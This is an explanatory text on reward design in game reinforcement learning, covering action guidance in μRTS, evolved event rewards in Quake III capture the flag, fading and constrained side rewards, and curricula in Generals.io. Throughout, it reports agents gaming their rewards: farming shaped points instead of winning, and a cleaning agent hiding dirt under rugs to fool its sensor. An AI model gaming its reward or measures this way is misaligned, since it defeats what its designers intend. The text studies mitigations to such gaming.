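μRTS is a small strategy game in which players harvest resources, build workers and combat units, and attack each other's bases. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *Action Guidance*, trained agents to beat an opponent that acts mostly at random. The reward they cared about was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They also wrote a shaped reward:

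| Event | Shaped reward |
|---|---|
| Winning | 5 |
| Producing a combat unit | 7 |
| Producing a worker | 1 |
| Harvesting or returning resources | 1 each time |
| Making a valid attack | 1 |
| Constructing a building | 0.2 |
| Getting closer to the enemy base | 0.2 per unit of distance |

The reward function gave the agent more for building one combat unit than for winning. In one recorded game, an agent trained on this reward built an army and attacked, but still had not won at time step 6,000. An agent trained with action guidance was about to win at step 440.

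Resources run out in μRTS, so an agent can't produce units forever. Huang and Ontañón think very different ways of playing earned similar amounts of shaped reward. If so, the shaped reward gave the agent little incentive to finish the game, even if finishing would have reduced that reward only slightly.

Action guidance trains two agents together. The auxiliary agent learns from the shaped reward. The main agent learns only from the match outcome and never receives the shaped reward. They share each game, and at every step one of the two policies chooses the action:

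1. For an initial period, the auxiliary policy chooses 95% of the actions.
2. Its share then falls steadily, in most versions to zero.
3. From then on, the main agent plays alone.

Both agents learn from every game, so the main agent learns from wins it could not yet have produced itself. However, a combat unit has no value to the main agent unless the unit leads to a win.

The difficulty is that the main agent is learning from actions that another policy mostly chose. The standard correction weights each action by how likely the main agent was to choose it, compared with the policy $\pi_b$ that did choose it:

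$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{main}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

If the auxiliary policy chose an attack with probability 0.5 and the main policy would have chosen it with probability 0.1, the attack is weighted by the ratio 0.1/0.5, so it counts a fifth as much. An exact correction multiplies these ratios over the whole game, which makes learning very unstable. Forty ratios of 0.8 multiply to about 0.0001, and forty of 1.2 to about 1,500. Huang and Ontañón instead used each step's ratio separately and limited its effect, as the PPO algorithm does. This makes learning steadier, but the correction is only approximate.

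They also suspected that the main agent settled on a poor policy too early because so many of its early updates came from play with no reward. In some versions they skipped those updates. The table gives the average match outcome over 10 training runs, with the spread they reported.

| Training method | All updates | Skipping updates without reward |
|---|---|---|
| Match outcome only | −0.07 ± 0.03 | −0.05 ± 0.03 |
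| Shaped reward | 0.08 ± 0.17 | not tested |
| Guidance, slow handover (7 million steps) | 0.11 ± 0.35 | 0.52 ± 0.35 |
| Guidance, fast handover (1 million steps) | −0.06 ± 0.04 | −0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Guidance, auxiliary keeps half of the actions | 0.40 ± 0.37 | 0.30 ± 0.42 |

A score of 1 would mean winning every game. The best version scored 0.52, far more than the shaped reward did, but the spread of its scores suggests that some runs learned to win and others didn't. Its result also depended on skipping the updates without reward. Skipping them lowered the score when the auxiliary agent kept half of the actions, and Huang and Ontañón call the evidence for skipping them inconclusive. The fast handover did no better than training on the outcome alone.

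A slow handover can pass the auxiliary agent's habits on to the main agent, as happened in an easier task where the agent only had to produce combat units. Agents trained on the shaped reward harvested all the resources first because harvesting brought easy points, and one had three combat units at step 1,410. After a fast handover, an agent produced units while it was still harvesting and had three at step 890. After a slow handover, the main agent still harvested everything first. The handover has to last long enough for the main agent to see wins, but not so long that it keeps the auxiliary agent's habits. The best length differed between the two tasks.

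The method also requires training an auxiliary agent on the shaped reward. That agent has to win at least occasionally, or the main agent has nothing to learn from. The study used a weak opponent, so it doesn't show how well guidance works against a competent one.

*Gym-μRTS* (2021), a follow-up in the same game, trained agents on shaped rewards. Different training runs usually ended with nearly the same shaped return, but their win-loss results could differ drastically.

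### Letting wins choose the side rewards

If training runs differ this much, a designer can train many agents, keep the ones that win and copy their rewards. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind automated this in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018). Their agents played capture the flag in a modified version of the shooter Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins.

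The game awards points for certain events, such as 6 for capturing the flag, 1 for picking it up and 2 for tagging an opponent who carries it. Jaderberg and colleagues let each agent have its own values for 13 events. If $\rho_t$ is the event at step $t$ and $w(\rho_t)$ is what the agent gets for it, training works on two levels:

$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w(\rho_t)\Big], \qquad J_{\text{outer}} = \mathbb{P}(\text{the agent's team wins}).$$

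The inner level of training uses ordinary reinforcement learning to raise the agent's total event reward. The outer level uses an evolutionary process to adjust the reward for each event so that the agent is more likely to win. This process ran on a population of 30 agents that played with and against each other, each starting with random event rewards.

At intervals, the program compared two agents from the population, using ratings based on their match results. If the first was losing to the second, it copied the second's policy, event rewards and training settings. The program then gave most of the copied values a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down, and let the agent train for 1,000 games before the next change. An agent that farmed tags at the expense of captures would lose matches and have its event rewards replaced by a better agent's.

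The values shifted over 450,000 games. Early on, agents gave themselves a large reward for picking up the flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled. A designer who fixed the values in advance would have had to choose between helping beginners and experts.

The evolved agents won more often than strong human players. Agents trained on the game's default points levelled off below that level, and an agent rewarded only for the result learned nothing. That failure is weaker evidence against win-only training than it appears, because a game lasts 4,500 steps and the discount factor was 0.99, which gave the final result a weight of about $2 \times 10^{-20}$ at the start of a game. OpenAI Five's win-only run used a much longer horizon for this reason.

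The full agents also had a different network design, so the evolved rewards don't account for the whole improvement. A side test without opponents comes closer to isolating their effect. Two agents trained with the default points scored 14 flags per match, and two that differed only in having evolved rewards scored 23. Adding the new network design raised the score to 37.

The method needs a lot of computing power. It trained 30 agents at once and ran 1,920 copies of the game in parallel. Jaderberg and colleagues say that the population tends to lose its variety and that the selection is greedy, so it can discard rewards that would have helped later. Winning within the population also doesn't guarantee winning against other opponents. After six hours of practice on one fixed map, two professional game testers worked out the agents' preferred routes and beat them consistently, though the testers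 won only 25% of games when the maps kept changing.

Like BARFI, the method needs some wins to judge the side rewards by. A match between two teams usually has a winner, but in NetHack every agent in the population would fail to win.

### Fading side rewards out

Designers can get part of the same effect much more cheaply by reducing the side rewards during training until only the win reward is left. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) rewarded simulated fighters for basic skills such as standing and walking, then gradually reduced this reward to zero. The fighters spent most of their training on the reward for winning. *CompetEvo* (2024) uses a simple formula for a similar contest, where $R_d$ is the frequent side reward, $R_s$ the reward for winning, $t$ the current round of training and $T$ the round in which the side reward disappears:

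$$R = \kappa R_d + (1-\kappa) R_s, \qquad \kappa = \max\left(\frac{T-t}{T},\, 0\right).$$

In the long corridor, with 1 point per kill, 10 for the exit and $\gamma = 0.99$, the exit had to be worth about 15.6 kills for leaving to be the better policy. Under this formula, the exit reaches that value when $\kappa$ falls to 0.39. The best policy for the first 61% of the schedule is therefore to stay by the door and kill enemies, and by the end of that period the agent may have stopped trying anything else. If it still hasn't found the exit when the kill reward disappears, it has to learn from the sparse exit reward alone.

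A designer can reduce this risk by phasing out side rewards in stages. *Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* (2023) describes a game in which one network controls many units and owning more cities is the key to winning. Training on wins alone produced a win rate of about zero. Frequent rewards for basic skills raised it to 50%, where it stopped improving. A second stage rewarded the final result according to the number of cities owned, and the win rate levelled off at 85%. A last stage that rewarded only wins and losses raised it to about 90%. The win rate had levelled off before each change of reward, so extra training time can't explain these gains. However, the middle stage worked because the researchers knew which intermediate result mattered.

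Choosing a schedule for reducing a side reward is hard. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), Chen, Hong and colleagues tested novelty bonuses in 61 Atari games. A bonus that faded steadily did better overall than a constant one. But in Carnival, a method that automatically adjusted the bonus gave it more weight late in training, and the score jumped. A fixed schedule would have removed the bonus by then.

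### Treating side aims as constraints

A designer who needs only a certain amount of a behaviour can set a constraint instead of giving points for it. For example, the constraint might require the agent to kill at least one enemy in 90% of games. Once the agent meets that target, further kills earn no points.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, developed a constrained reinforcement learning method for video game characters at Ubisoft. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, and while staying out of lava and keeping some energy 99% of the time. They first tried ordinary penalties, testing seven sizes for each rule. With two of the rules, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that obeyed both and navigated well, and with all three, none of the 343 combinations did.

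They then let the training process set the weights. If $J_R$ is the return on the main task, $J_{C_k}$ measures how often the agent breaks rule $k$, and $d_k$ is the permitted rate, the agent maximises

$$J_R - \sum_k \lambda_k\,(J_{C_k} - d_k).$$

The weight $\lambda_k$ rises while the agent breaks rule $k$ too often and falls towards zero when it complies. The designer chooses how often the agent may break the rule, which is easier to judge than how many points to deduct for breaking it.

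This worked for each rule separately. But when Roy and colleagues imposed five rules at once, the agent obeyed them and never learned to reach the goal. It could easily comply with every rule as long as it didn't try to do its task. The result resembles farming, even though there was no side reward, because the method prioritizes the constraints over the main task.

Roy and colleagues fixed this by making success a constraint too, with a target of reaching the goal in 99% of episodes. They also used the weight on that constraint to strengthen the main reward, which included small rewards for progress. The agent then learned first to reach the goal and then to follow the rules. The same approach worked with four rules on a larger map, though training took up to 50 million steps. Constraints therefore keep winning as the goal only if the designer makes winning a constraint as well.

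Training can also fail if the agent can't meet a target. When the researchers told the agent never to touch the ground, the weight on that rule grew without limit and training collapsed. They solved this by making all the weights add up to 1.

Chen and colleagues instead put the constraint on the main task. Their agent may seek novelty only if it scores at least as high in the game as the best policy for score alone. Nobody knows that best policy in advance, so they train a second policy on the score and use it as the standard. When the novelty-seeking policy scores lower than the second policy, training gives the score more weight.

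Each result is the probability that a run with one method beats a run with another in the same game. Across all 61 games, an agent with an ordinary novelty bonus had a 49% chance of beating one trained on the score alone, so the bonus helped about as often as it hurt. With the constraint, the chance rose to 65%. The constrained method had a 59% chance of beating the fading bonus.

The method is less reliable with other kinds of novelty bonus. It also doesn't stop an agent from pursuing an endless source of novelty in a game where neither policy has scored yet, because both scores are zero and the constraint is already satisfied. The constraint is based on the game's score, so in CoastRunners the method would preserve the boat's circling.

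### Constraints that the agent meets without changing its play

Two experiments from October 2026 show that a constraint works only as well as what it constrains is measured. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* trained a μRTS agent to follow 16 commands, such as building heavy units or attacking. Each command had a target success rate of 80%, and its weight rose when the agent missed that target. A second program chose commands to suit the opponent.

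Against the two strongest opponents it hadn't met in training, this system won 97% and 34% of its games, while an ordinary agent with the same training budget won 55% and 1%. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the constraints contributed.

The researchers also replayed games with and without particular commands. An order to build heavy units raised their share of new units from zero to 100%. Orders to attack and to harass the enemy had no measurable effect on where the agent sent its units. The agent had met both targets almost exactly, at 79%, but evidently because its usual play already satisfied them.

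The system includes a guard against commands that the agent can't learn. If a command's success rate stops improving while its weight is near the maximum, the guard temporarily cuts the weight to its minimum so training can return to the game. The researchers describe the guard as a heuristic, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever meet the target.

Osei (2026) penalised the unwanted behaviour directly in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. The agent has to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, but its reward comes from a sensor that counts cells without visible dirt. Trained on the sensor alone, it covered two pieces with rugs and delivered none. Osei then subtracted 2 points each time the agent covered dirt, and 2 more if it was still carrying dirt at the end. An agent trained with these penalties covered nothing and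 delivered two of the four pieces.

Osei concludes that the penalty eliminated the exploit, but also reports that the new agent picked up three pieces and ended the episode holding one, which is the second behaviour the penalty was meant to stop. The agent also needed recordings of honest play, which made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote those recordings, and the agent slid back towards its old results. The experiment used a single fixed layout, and a penalty of this kind works only against exploits the designer already knows about.

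A simpler safeguard is to multiply rewards instead of adding them. In *Example Learning Environments*, a set of training tasks from the game engine maker Unity, a walking creature's reward is its speed score multiplied by its score for facing the right way. Both scores range from 0 to 1, so a creature that faces the goal but stands still earns nothing. Multiplying stops the agent from collecting only the easiest reward, but not from repeating a loop of actions that earns reward.

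### Making the win easier to reach

In some games, a designer can make wins common enough that the agent can learn without side rewards. In Generals.io, a strategy game on a grid, two players expand their territory and try to capture each other's base, which is hidden at first. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) gave their agent 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no other reward.

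On a full-size map, the bases are at least 17 steps apart, and an untrained agent rarely finds the enemy's base by chance. The researchers therefore started with bases 2 to 6 steps apart. They moved the bases further apart whenever the agent won at least 60% of 512 test games against a random opponent, reaching the full distance after five stages. The win condition stayed the same throughout, so the agent never had to unlearn a substitute goal.

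After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. An earlier agent, which learned from expert games and used potential-based shaping, had reached only the top 25 of the public rankings. This is not a controlled comparison, because the new agent also had a far faster simulator and a different network.

This approach requires a game that a designer can shorten without changing what it takes to win. A designer can easily move two bases closer together, but shortening NetHack would need saved games from somebody who had nearly won. The approach also needs a win signal steady enough to learn from. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that the win rate was too sparse and unstable for training language models in games of bluffing and hidden roles. The researchers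 instead trained the models on weighted measures of social skill, and recorded the win rate separately to check whether better scores on those measures led to more wins.
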